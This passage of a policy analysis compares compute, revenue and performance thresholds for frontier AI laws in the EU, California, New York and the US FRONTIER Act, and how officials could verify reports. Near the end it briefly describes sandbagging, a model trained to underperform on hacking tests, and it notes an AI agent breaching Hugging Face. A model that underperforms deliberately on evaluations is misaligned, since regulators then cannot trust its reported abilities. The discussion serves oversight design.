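Designation makes the European trigger an "either" rule without requiring every small developer to run tests. Developers also don't have to guess how the Commission would weigh the criteria, because their duties start only after it names their model. After six months, a developer with new reasons can ask the Commission to reconsider a designation.

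The weakness is that the Commission has to find the model first. That is easy when a model is publicly available and has thousands of business customers, but much harder when a small company sells it to a few security firms, and its developer has no duty to draw attention to it.

### State laws and the addition of company size

American legislators have mostly combined compute thresholds with financial ones. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers of foundation models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Each must publish a report when it releases a new model and tell the state about critical safety incidents. A covered developer is a "large frontier developer" if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. It must then also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and send the state summaries of the risks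 from its internal use of models.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, now uses the same two figures. The version that the legislature passed in June 2025 instead covered developers that had spent more than $100 million in total on compute for frontier models. It also counted a model distilled from a frontier model as a frontier model if the distillation used more than $5 million of compute. Distilling a model with 2 × 10^25 operations costs about $14 million at Heim and Koessler's price of $70 million for 10^26 operations. The resulting model would have counted as a frontier model, but the act would not have covered a small firm that had trained nothing else, because its total spending would have been far below $100 million.

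Illinois passed its own frontier-model bill, SB 315, shortly before a federal draft appeared in June 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. SB 315 also adds a test of company size. Utah came close to passing a similar law, HB 286, which combined thresholds of 10^26 operations and $500 million in annual revenue for its heaviest duties. The White House called that bill "unfixable", and it died in the state Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

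Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, wrote the federal discussion draft, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*. It kept the cutoff of 10^26 operations, but a developer had duties as a frontier developer only if its revenue in the previous year exceeded $50 million, and it fell into the large category only if that revenue exceeded $500 million.

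In California, a revenue test determines how much a developer must do, while in the June draft it also determined whether the developer was covered at all. If a new laboratory raised $3 billion from investors and trained a model with 2 × 10^26 operations before selling anything, it would have the lighter duties in California. Under the June draft it would have had none, however capable its model was.

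The AI Kill Switch Act, which Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced in July 2026, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to slow or shut down an AI system. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), training the system must have cost more than $100 million in computing at US cloud prices. An operator that offers the system to others must also have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year.

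Requiring both makes sense for a power to switch off a product. But a newly released system has no earnings from the previous year, so unless officials treat it as a new version of an older system, the bill could fail to cover it during the months when its abilities are least familiar. According to the article, the bill also covers only systems offered to third parties. The sponsors introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed that an agent built on its models, including one it had not released, had breached Hugging Face.

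Unlike a fixed limit on operations, the $100 million cutoff allows more operations each year as computing prices fall, without anyone amending it, even though better methods reduce the compute needed for any given ability. At Heim and Koessler's 2024 price, $100 million buys about 1.4 × 10^26 operations. If prices keep halving every 2.1 years, it will buy about 3.8 × 10^26 in 2027.

### The FRONTIER Act

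Obernolte and Trahan split their draft into separate bills and put its safety provisions in the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill. It is the closest Congress has to a successor to BIS's proposal. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would write the regulations, receive the reports and license outside assessors.

A frontier model under the bill is a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. The copy of the bill on Rep. Trahan's website prints the cutoff as "10✖26", which would literally be 260 operations, but her office's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) gives 10^26. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or "other substantial modification" that the developer applies to an earlier model. A company therefore can't avoid the cutoff by dividing its training into stages, a question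 that BIS left open.

The bill then sorts developers into three tiers, and developers in each tier also have all the duties of the tiers below. The financial tests cover the previous 36 months and include a company's affiliates.

| Tier | Who is in it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or started training, a frontier model | Publish a report when releasing a model; report critical safety incidents to Commerce within 72 hours |
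| Large | Also has over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending | Publish and follow a risk framework; hire an outside auditor every year; register with Commerce; report on risks from internal use, normally every three months |
| Very large | Also has over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending | Retain a licensed assessor, which reports to Commerce at least every six months |

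The lowest tier has no money test, which corrects the June draft's treatment of the laboratory with $3 billion and no sales. That laboratory would have to publish a report on its model and disclose incidents. It would still not be "large", even after spending $2 billion on AI, because the large tier also requires revenue. At $70 million a run, $1 billion pays for about 14 runs at the compute cutoff, so a company that spends that much has presumably built a serious AI operation. The additional $50 million revenue test seems to do little except keep well-funded companies with few customers out of the large tier.

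Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican who co-sponsored the bill, said in a statement carried by Capitol Releases that it focuses on only a "handful of companies". That describes the upper tiers well, but the lowest tier could grow much larger because the compute count includes the compute used to train the original model. If someone publishes a model trained with 1.2 × 10^26 operations, a small firm that fine-tunes it has, on a literal reading, produced another frontier model. The Under Secretary would have to write criteria for what counts as a substantial modification, and those criteria could exclude minor changes. Without such criteria, the bill could cover hundreds of firms that had each added very little.

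The bill's tiers depend on compute, revenue and spending, not performance, although *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) describes the bill as setting obligations according to what a system can do. Performance matters later, because large developers would have to choose their own risk thresholds, assess each model against them and review the results when deciding whether to release it or use it internally. The Secretary of Commerce could also suspend or restrict a frontier model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would expire after 45 days. A final order would require a written finding and expire after 90 days.

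The bill uses a compute threshold to select models for closer examination, and the amount of examination depends on company size. Its main defect, shared by any compute threshold, is that it misses dangerous models trained with less compute. Here, a model trained with less than 10^26 operations falls outside every tier and the emergency power. The Under Secretary could raise the threshold but not lower it, and the bill has no equivalent of the European power to designate a smaller model.

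Under the FRONTIER Act, Commerce would also learn about individual training runs later than under BIS's 2024 proposal, which called for quarterly notices covering runs planned for the next six months. A developer in the Act's lowest tier first reports on a model when it releases the model or when something goes wrong. A large developer has to register, but its registration lists names, offices, owners and contacts, not planned runs. The bill imposes more duties than BIS's proposal but would give officials less help in checking a developer's security before thieves could copy the weights.

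One phrase in the definitions could delay coverage further. The bill applies to anyone who has "initiated the training of" a frontier model, but it defines a foundation model as one "made available or used" in commerce, and a half-trained model is arguably neither. The June draft did not contain the commerce condition. The sponsors may have added it to base the bill on Congress's constitutional power over commerce, without noticing the conflict.

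The House received the bill on 23 July and referred it to the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science, Space, and Technology Committee, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). Obernolte told an industry conference in September that he hoped for a hearing in November and that the parts of the package might reach the floor in December. Trahan then began to rewrite the bill and released a summary of the new version on 19 November. Ten days later, Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reported that the full text was still unreleased.

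According to the article, the original bill would stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. The rewritten version would allow state laws that are more protective than the federal one. A state might then add a lower compute cutoff or a capability test, which could change which developers are covered. The article mentions no change to the federal thresholds.

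As of early December 2026, the FRONTIER Act is not in force, and it will lapse if it does not pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) notes that Democrats will control the next Congress, so the rewritten version is a better guide to what may come than the July text.

### Regulating the company instead of the model

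The upper tiers of these laws rest partly on the idea that government should regulate the companies at the frontier instead of trying to identify dangerous models. Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan make this case in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). They would base the trigger on a feature of the company, such as its annual spending on AI research and development.

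Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that model-based triggers are brittle. Reasoning models can gain a great deal from computation that a pre-training threshold ignores, and the next change in method may make the next threshold ineffective. They also argue that whether thieves can steal a model's weights depends on the company's security, and whether a model causes trouble inside the laboratory depends on how the staff use and supervise it. In their view, a rule aimed at the company can address such conduct across all its models while leaving start-ups free to experiment.

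A company trigger also avoids most of the counting problems of a compute threshold. Nobody has to decide whether reinforcement learning belongs to the same run as pre-training, or whether 50 specialised versions are one model or 50. If a covered company trains a small student model from a large teacher model, officials can ask about both. The trigger would also have covered both GPT-5 and GPT-4.5, regardless of which took more compute to train. Accountants already audit large companies' books, so a spending figure is fairly easy to check. The company knows months ahead that it is likely to be covered, although officials can't tell from its spending when a particular run will take place.

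One objection to using company size is that a small company can train a dangerous model. On the cautious estimate, $2.6 million now pays for a training run that matches one costing $70 million in 2023. A firm with 20 staff can afford that, and it may have weaker security than a large laboratory. Company size, like a large compute budget, better predicts who will develop a new ability first than who will copy it a year later.

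A spending trigger can also cover large companies that it shouldn't, such as a car manufacturer that might spend $1 billion on driving software without building anything that could help with a cyberattack. The FRONTIER Act avoids this by applying its spending test only to developers that have a frontier model, so the test only determines which tier they are in. Ball and Ramakrishnan's argument therefore supports applying heavier duties to a whole company better than it supports dropping the model requirement from the trigger.

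Financial thresholds are also harder to draft than they seem. The FRONTIER Act counts spending on AI "security" and "evaluation" towards its thresholds, so a developer just below $1 billion could move into a stricter tier by hiring more security staff. This gives such developers a small incentive to limit that spending.

The definition of an affiliate has a larger gap. Legislators include affiliates so that a company can't split into pieces that each fall below the cutoff. But the bill defines an affiliate by control "through an intermediary", which leaves out the more common case of a parent that owns a subsidiary directly. Read literally, the definition would exclude that parent's revenue from the subsidiary's total. This is surely a drafting mistake, and adding "directly or" would fix it.

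Large developers might prefer company-based rules because a company with hundreds of lawyers can handle an audit more easily than a growing competitor. A sharp cutoff also gives the competitor a reason to stay just below it or to sell itself to a company above it. Tiers reduce this problem because each step adds only some of the duties.

### Four developers under four rules

Four invented developers show what these choices mean in practice. All are US companies that sell in Europe.

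A large laboratory trains a general model with 3 × 10^26 operations. Over the last 36 months, it has had $8 billion in revenue and spent $15 billion on AI. A small firm with 20 staff distils a general model from another company's, using 2 × 10^25 operations, and the result is very good at hacking. A forecasting firm trains a weather model with 1.2 × 10^26 operations. A fourth company downloads an open general model trained with 8 × 10^25 operations and adds 3 × 10^25 operations of reinforcement learning to make it better at drafting contracts.

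The cyber test simplifies the approach in Executive Order 14409. It covers any model that completes at least half of a set of hacking tasks. Suppose the laboratory's model completes 70% of them, the small firm's 65%, the contract model 35% and the weather model none.

| Developer | BIS rule, 2024 | FRONTIER Act | EU presumption | Cyber test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large laboratory, 3 × 10^26 | Yes | Yes, very large tier | Yes | Yes |
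| Small firm, distilled model, 2 × 10^25 | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Forecasting firm, 1.2 × 10^26 | Yes | No | No | No |
| Contract company, 8 × 10^25 plus 3 × 10^25 | No | Yes, lowest tier | Yes | No |

All four rules cover the laboratory, but officials would hear about its model at different times. BIS would have received a notice up to six months before the training run. The European Commission gets one within two weeks after the laboratory learns that the run will pass 10^25 operations. Under the FRONTIER Act, Commerce would already know the company and its assessor, but might not learn of this model until the assessor reported or the laboratory released it. The cyber test would not lead to a notice until the laboratory had a model to test.

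The small firm's model is below both American compute thresholds by a factor of five. The EU covers it because the EU cutoff is ten times lower, and the model's hacking ability matters only if the firm tries to rebut the presumption. If the firm had used only 8 × 10^24 operations, the model would have been below the EU cutoff too, and the Commission would have had to find and designate it. The cyber test identifies the model directly, if someone runs the test. The 2026 order's framework is voluntary, so the firm could decline to submit the model before release.

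The firm is far too small to meet any of the revenue tests, so adding one to the cyber test would exclude the developer that the cyber test was best suited to identify.

The forecasting firm would have had to notify BIS, whose regulatory text applied to any AI model. The FRONTIER Act and the AI Act both apply their compute thresholds only to general-purpose models, and the European Commission's guidelines give weather modelling as an example of a task too narrow to qualify. This requirement excludes harmless models with almost no extra work, because a developer knows before training whether it is building a forecaster or a general assistant.

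A model trained only to find software flaws, or only on biological sequences, might not be general either, so the FRONTIER Act might not cover it. President Biden's order set a separate cutoff of 10^23 operations for biological models. The Act has no such cutoff, so a specialised biological model could stay outside it at any size.

The contract company's finished model took a total of 1.1 × 10^26 operations to train. BIS counted training runs, and the company's own run used only 3 × 10^25. The FRONTIER Act also counts the earlier training, so the model passes 10^26. The added training is 37.5% of the original compute, which exceeds Europe's one-third limit for modifications and makes the company the provider of a new model in the systemic-risk class.

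If the company had added only 2.5 × 10^25 operations, or 31% of the original compute, the EU would not have treated it as a new provider. But the total would still have been 1.05 × 10^26, enough to meet the FRONTIER Act's compute threshold.

The result under California's SB 53 is less certain. Like the FRONTIER Act, SB 53 counts the original run and later training together. But in the text reproduced by Counsel Stack, a legal database, it defines a frontier developer as a person who "has used, or intends to use" enough computing power to meet the cutoff. The contract company could argue that it used only 3 × 10^25 operations and that somebody else used the rest. The FRONTIER Act omits those words but still refers to a developer that has trained a model "using" the required compute, so the company could make the same argument there, with less support from the text.

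It is debatable whether this company should have to report. Its model drafts contracts and is mediocre at hacking, so on those facts the report that the two rules require is unnecessary. In the lowest American tier, that is a small burden. In Europe, the company must evaluate the model and reduce its risks unless it persuades the Commission that the model does not belong in the class.

The cyber test works best in this example because it covers both models that are good at hacking and neither of the others. But that result depends on the scores being accurate and hacking being the only danger. If the fourth company had used its 3 × 10^25 operations to train its model on virology, the model's hacking score might still be 35%. The cyber test would then miss a model that both the FRONTIER Act and the EU presumption would bring to officials' attention.

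## Checking reports and revising the threshold

The four invented developers all told the truth about their training runs and test scores. Real developers may miscount or prefer not to be covered, so an agency needs ways to check what companies report and to find those that fail to report. The Defense Production Act lets officials inspect records and premises and take sworn testimony, but they first need a reason to suspect a particular company. For compute, people outside the company can provide that reason.

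### Who else knows how much compute a developer used

BIS's 2024 proposal would have required reports from owners of large computing clusters as well as from developers, which provided a cross-check. If a developer rented a cluster and hid a run, the owner's notice could still lead BIS to the run. But the owner would have had to give notice only when it acquired or built the cluster. The topics BIS committed to asking about, as listed in the Federal Register, did not include a cluster's location, capacity or tenants, although President Biden's order had called for the first two. Unless BIS added a question about tenants, it would not have known who was using the cluster.

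Cloud providers know how many chip-hours each customer uses, because they bill for them. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, describe an audit in which the provider collects its allocation logs and bills for each customer, estimates the operations by the hardware method, and checks the result against the chip-hours it billed. The provider would send the totals to BIS or an accredited auditor twice a year. They designed the audit for limits on foreign customers, but the calculation is the same for American customers. Where the provider can't measure utilisation, it would assume a standard figure. If that figure were 40% and the chips ran at 30%, the estimate would be a third too high.

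A developer could also split a run of 1.2 × 10^26 operations among three providers. Each would bill for 4 × 10^25 operations, which would look unremarkable on its own. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that providers share information, as banks do to detect fraud. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) goes further and suggests that, before renting a developer enough compute to cross the threshold, a provider could ask for proof that the developer has notified the government. Neither idea helps when a developer owns its data centres, because it would be auditing itself.

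For those developers, officials could count chips using sales records, serial numbers and visits. Experience with export controls is discouraging. US prosecutors allege that three men linked to the server maker Super Micro helped smuggle chips to China and showed inspectors non-working replicas with copied serial-number stickers. Export inspectors check that chips are still at a site, whereas a company evading a reporting rule would hide chips or misdescribe their use, and a visit to its declared site would not reveal an undeclared one. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that infrared imaging can find undeclared data centres from their heat.

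Inspections also take staff. Avellar and Grunewald doubt that even the $450 million requested for BIS in fiscal year 2027 would close its resource gap. They favor using private auditors, but no system for accrediting them exists yet.

Power use may reveal a large training run because the chips calculate, exchange results and start again thousands of times, so the power they draw rises and falls in a rhythm. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) looked for this rhythm in simulated data from a whole facility's meter. When the operator didn't try to hide the training, their method detected at least 96% of runs, with a false alarm rate of 1%. The most effective way to hide a run was to vary the amount of work in each step, but in small experiments, models trained this way needed about two to four times as much compute to learn equally well.

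In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) instead measured real chips on a small scale, using a sensor around the supply cable. The monitor learned the pattern of permitted work from a recording, then caught nearly all the training hidden among such work. But if the operator trained a model during that recording, the monitor could miss later training without any sign that something was wrong.

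Both experiments test whether training is taking place, which would matter most under a treaty that banned it. American developers train models openly, so BIS would want to know how much compute they used. A power record can at least show how many hours the chips were busy, and *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute* (2026) derives an upper limit on the hidden computation that a given record allows. It also explains that an outside sensor is useful because the operator controls the hardware that contains the chips' own activity counters.

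In the longer term, chips might record how much computation goes into training a model. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes a design in which a secure processor attaches a "receipt" to each intermediate result, showing how much computation went into it. An auditor could trace the receipts back to the untrained model and add them up. This would settle many disputes over what to count, such as whether a company included training done by another firm, but developers would first need chips with such processors.

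### A consistency check

Suppose a company that already reports one large run tells BIS about a second model. According to the company, it trained this one with 8 × 10^25 operations, on 50,000 H100 chips, over 90 days. At 40% of their 16-bit peak, those chips would have performed

50,000 × (9.89 × 10^14) × 0.4 × (7.8 × 10^6 seconds) ≈ 1.5 × 10^26 operations.

That is nearly twice the reported figure and well over the cutoff. Even at 30% utilisation, the total would be about 1.15 × 10^26. The company may still be telling the truth, and BIS can request records to check each possible explanation.

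| Explanation | What must be true | Record to request |
|---|---|---|
| The chips ran slowly | They averaged 21% of peak | Utilisation and power logs |
| The run kept stopping | Training was active for 47 of the 90 days | Job logs |
| Some chips did other work | About 26,000 of the 50,000 were training | Allocation records |
| The chips repeated calculations | They performed 1.2 × 10^26 operations, at 31% of peak | Training settings |
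| The company trained something else too | Another model took up to 7.4 × 10^25 operations | Allocation records and saved models |

The repeated calculations are the hardest to judge. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives an example in which the chips perform 1.5 times as many operations as the developer declares. That factor would bring this company's total to 1.2 × 10^26, and a slightly low utilisation explains the rest. The company would then have reported honestly by the Frontier Model Forum's method but still have exceeded BIS's cutoff, if "using" is read literally.

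If the company had trained another model, neither run would be reportable on its own. BIS would want to know whether the second run was a continuation of the first.

Officials can rule out a hidden training run without accounting for every chip-hour. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes compute accounting, in which an operator adds up the work it can prove and shows that too little capacity remains for a violation. If 50% is the highest plausible utilisation, the cluster could have performed at most 1.92 × 10^26 operations in 90 days. Subtracting the declared run leaves 1.12 × 10^26, enough for a hidden run over the 10^26 cutoff. If the company can prove that the whole cluster spent six of the 90 days serving customers, the remainder drops below 10^26, and the cluster could not have completed a hidden run of that size in that period.

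BIS could also check the figure against the model's size and training data. If the company reports 400 billion active parameters, it must have trained on about 33 trillion tokens to reach 8 × 10^25 operations, and its data records should show that. To deceive BIS, a company would have to falsify both sets of records so that they agreed.

In this example, however, the cluster's owner would not have had to report it, because 50,000 H100s fall just below BIS's cluster cutoff, even at 8 bits. Without a cloud provider's bill or the chip seller's records, BIS would have had to rely on the developer for the number of chips, and the developer could have understated that too.

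Outsiders have far less information. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025) noted in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* that many models had no public estimate of training compute at the end of 2024, so counts of models over a cutoff could be too low. Even for GPT-5, the published judgement only compared its training compute with that of GPT-4.5. It is unclear how many of the leading closed models of 2026 have a reliable public estimate. A journalist or a rival company is therefore unlikely to notice a false compute report, and officials who can demand records would have to do most of the checking.

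### Checking a performance claim

A cloud bill is good evidence of how much compute a developer used because the provider prepared it to get paid. Nobody keeps a similar record of a model's hacking skill, so officials have to test the model again to check a low score.

Suppose a developer reports that its model completes 42% of a set of 400 hacking tasks, and the cutoff is 50%. Officials test the model on 100 of the tasks, chosen at random, and it completes 56. If its true rate were 42%, a result that high would happen less than 1% of the time. The developer may still have reported honestly, since the officials may have written better instructions, allowed more attempts or used a newer version of the model.

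The test therefore has to be repeatable. The developer would need to keep an unchanged copy of the model it tested, along with the harness, the instructions, the spending limit and the full record of each attempt. Officials could first repeat the test exactly, to see whether the developer reported it honestly. They could then try harder to see whether the model can do more, since even an honest report can understate a model's abilities.

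Giving the government access to a model poses risks for both sides. If the developer hands over the weights, it must trust the government to keep them from being stolen. If officials test the model on the developer's machines, the developer can see the questions and may train its next model on them. Heim and Koessler add that published results could reveal a company's technical progress to its competitors. In 2024 they also doubted that regulators had the necessary expertise, and they found no mature industry of outside testers that could do the work instead.

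The developer might also have trained the model to do badly on the test, a practice called sandbagging. Officials who repeated the test exactly would then get the same low score. They would need to train the model further to recover the ability, which takes more skill than comparing a report with an invoice.

### Staying under the cutoff

The obvious way to avoid reporting under a compute threshold is to spread the compute out. A developer might divide training into stages, place parts of the work in different companies, build on a model that somebody else trained, or use more compute to run the model and less to train it. Developers also do most of these things for ordinary commercial reasons, so a rule that required proof of intent to evade would be hard to enforce. A better rule would count compute in a way that keeps these methods from helping a developer avoid reporting.

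A drafter can start by adding up the compute from all the training that produced one model, whenever it happened and whoever paid for it. The FRONTIER Act's sponsors took roughly this approach. Pistillo and Villalobos think a full count would cover too many minor modifications, noting that Hugging Face listed more than 80,000 modified versions of Meta's Llama models. They would count fine-tuning only when it exceeds 15% of the original compute, in one run or several combined, so that a developer could not keep fine-tuning out of the count by splitting it into smaller runs.

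They chose 15% because about that much extra compute produces a statistically detectable improvement in loss. But the calculation uses pre-training results, and they acknowledge in a footnote that one fine-tuning method greatly improved performance with only 0.1% to 1% of the original compute. The cutoff also treats similar models differently. If the original took 9 × 10^25 operations, adding 14% brings the total to 1.03 × 10^26, but the model stays exempt because the addition doesn't count. It would be simpler to have the original developer count everything it does to its own model, and apply a percentage only to other companies, which make most of the 80,000 versions.

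For student models, they suggest allowing for a compute saving of up to tenfold. With the full tenfold adjustment, a student trained with 1.2 × 10^25 operations would count as 1.2 × 10^26 and become reportable. But the savings they cite range from 60% to a factor of 50, so a single multiplier would be wrong for many students. Asking the developer whether it used a teacher, and which one, would be more informative than adjusting the number.

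A company could divide itself into smaller companies to stay below a size threshold, but counting affiliates together addresses this. It could also delay revenue until after the measurement date, but that is largely pointless under the FRONTIER Act, which repeats its 36-month measurement on the first day of every month.

**Performance.** A developer can stay under a performance cutoff by testing weakly, testing the wrong version or not testing at all. Fixed test conditions and a duty to report every result would prevent some of this. The rule could also require a report whenever a developer knows that its model has a listed ability, whatever the official score. In US export regulations, "knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability that something is true, and officials can infer that awareness when someone deliberately avoids the facts. BIS copied this definition into its 2024 proposal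 but never used the word in the duties it proposed. Using the definition in a performance trigger would make skipping a test riskier for a developer that could guess the result.

No definition will anticipate every arrangement, so the last safeguard is a power to designate a developer or model that the cutoff missed. The European Commission has this power. BIS has a weaker version, since it chose the recipients of its mandatory survey in January 2024 and could send another survey to a company below any cutoff. The questions would have to concern the defence industrial base, and BIS could require answers but not impose a continuing duty. That may be enough for a rule meant to gather information, provided that officials know the company exists.

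### Who may change the number

All three of the main texts include a way to revise the cutoff. The table compares them.

| | Executive Order 14110 | FRONTIER Act, July 2026 text | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Revoked | Pending | In force |
| Who decides | Commerce, after consulting security and energy officials | Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security | European Commission |
| Permitted direction | Either | Up only | Either |
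| Timing | "As needed on a regular basis" | Review at least every two years | "When necessary" |
| Minimum notice | None stated | 180 days | None stated |

The executive order gave the widest power to revise the threshold. It directed the Commerce Department to define and update the "technical conditions" for reporting, so the department could apparently have changed the measure as well as the number, for example by adding a test score. BIS had asked for comments on the model cutoff but proposed to leave it at 10^26 and change only the networking speed for clusters.

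Under the FRONTIER Act as Obernolte introduced it in the U.S. House of Representatives, the Under Secretary "may by regulation increase" the compute and financial thresholds. After each review, the Under Secretary must publish a decision, with reasons, on whether an increase is warranted. The aim is to cover the models and developers that present catastrophic risk and leave out the rest, taking into account improvements in algorithms and hardware, the cost of training, and inflation. If a review found that models trained with 3 × 10^25 operations had become dangerous, the Under Secretary could not lower the compute threshold to cover them.

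Article 51(3) of the AI Act requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary "to reflect the state of the art". It does so through a delegated act, which the European Parliament or the Council, which represents national governments, can block. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reported in February that a review of the compute threshold was among the year's priorities, citing an internal note seen by the news service MLex. Two months later, Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reported that the Commission had still not committed to a change, although experts and EU governments had urged one. Bertuzzi expected tens of models to pass the cutoff in the coming months.

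### Why the cutoff should fall, and why it should rise

Better training methods are a reason to lower the cutoff, while the growing number of models above it is a reason to raise it. The FRONTIER Act requires a review every two years. If training methods improve threefold a year, a cautious estimate, an agency that wanted to keep covering the same level of ability would have to divide 10^26 by nine after two years, giving 1.1 × 10^25. If the largest runs grow fivefold a year, an agency that wanted to keep the cutoff equally close to the frontier would have to multiply 10^26 by 25, giving 2.5 × 10^27, which is 225 times the lower cutoff.

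The agency therefore has to decide what the cutoff is for. If it wants warning of new abilities, it can raise the cutoff as the largest training runs grow. If it wants to know who has an ability that is already dangerous, it has to lower the cutoff and accept reports from many more companies. It could reduce the reporting burden by setting two cutoffs, a low one that requires a short notice and a high one that requires answers to the full set of questions, and revising each according to its purpose.

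Heim and Koessler add a reason for raising the threshold that the AI Act's guidance doesn't mention. Regulators set the original thresholds as a precaution, without knowing which models were dangerous, so they should expect to raise them if large models turn out to be safe. Heim and Koessler also think the Act's reference to "increased hardware efficiency" may rest on a misunderstanding. Cheaper computing lets more companies reach the threshold, but it doesn't make a model trained with 10^25 operations more dangerous.

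A power only to raise the threshold makes sense if 10^26 operations is already low enough. Congress would be assuming that no model below that threshold will need federal attention, or that it could pass a new law in time if one did. One reasonable argument for the restriction is that lowering the threshold can bring in hundreds of small companies that had no reason to follow the original debate, and elected legislators arguably ought to make that choice. But the evidence from GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp suggests that strong models need less compute than they used to, so Congress's assumption is getting weaker. A limited power to lower the threshold, perhaps to no less than 10^25 operations and only for the duty to send a notice, would protect small companies without requiring Congress to act each time methods improve.

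### Fixed, scheduled and relative cutoffs

An agency can choose a new threshold at each revision, or the law can set a formula for it. The table shows three approaches that all start at 10^26 operations in January 2027. The scheduled cutoff falls to a third of its previous value each year. The relative cutoff is a tenth of the largest run to date, assumed here to be 10^27 operations at the start and to grow fivefold a year.

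| Approach | January 2027 | January 2028 | January 2029 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 10^26 | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| Scheduled | 10^26 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^25 |
| Relative | 10^26 | 5 × 10^26 | 2.5 × 10^27 |

A fixed threshold is the easiest kind to plan around until the agency changes it, so the notice period matters. The FRONTIER Act's 180 days happens to match the six months that each of BIS's quarterly notices would have covered. With that much warning, a developer filling in a notice would know which threshold applied to every run in it. The rule should also specify whether a new threshold applies to runs already under way. Otherwise, a developer might have to start reporting halfway through a run that was exempt when it began.

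With a schedule, a developer can look up the cutoff years ahead. A company planning a run of 6 × 10^25 operations for March 2028 would know in 2027 that it will have to report. But legislators have to forecast how fast methods will improve, and the serious estimates differ by more than a factor of two. If methods improve sixfold a year, a schedule based on threefold would leave the cutoff four times too high after two years. An agency would need the power to correct the schedule, which makes the cutoff somewhat less predictable.

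A relative cutoff is hard to predict because it depends on what competitors do, often in secret. Kumar and Manning reduce this problem by having the regulator set the cutoff at the start of each three-month period, based on the largest model at that point. A developer whose run is six months away still can't know the exact number. But the largest run to date never gets smaller, so the cutoff can never fall. A developer below today's cutoff can be sure of staying exempt, and one above it may become exempt if the cutoff rises. The drawback is that the agency gradually stops receiving reports on smaller models, as it would if it had the power only to raise the threshold.

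Publishing a relative cutoff could also reveal a trade secret. If BIS announced a figure of 2 × 10^26, the public would know that a developer had completed a run of 2 × 10^27 and could probably guess which developer it was. The Defense Production Act generally requires BIS to keep developers' reports confidential. BIS could round the cutoff to a broad band or use only public estimates, but those estimates may not exist for the models with the largest training runs.

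California legislators tried a fourth approach in an early draft of SB 1047, a 2024 bill that the governor later vetoed. According to Pistillo and Villalobos, the draft covered any model that could reasonably be expected to perform as well on common benchmarks as one trained with 10^26 operations in 2024. The amount of compute needed for a model to be covered would have fallen automatically as methods improved, without anyone having to forecast the rate. But a developer would have had to predict its model's benchmark scores before training to know whether the bill applied. The legislators replaced this test with fixed compute and cost thresholds, and assigned a state agency to update them from January 2027.
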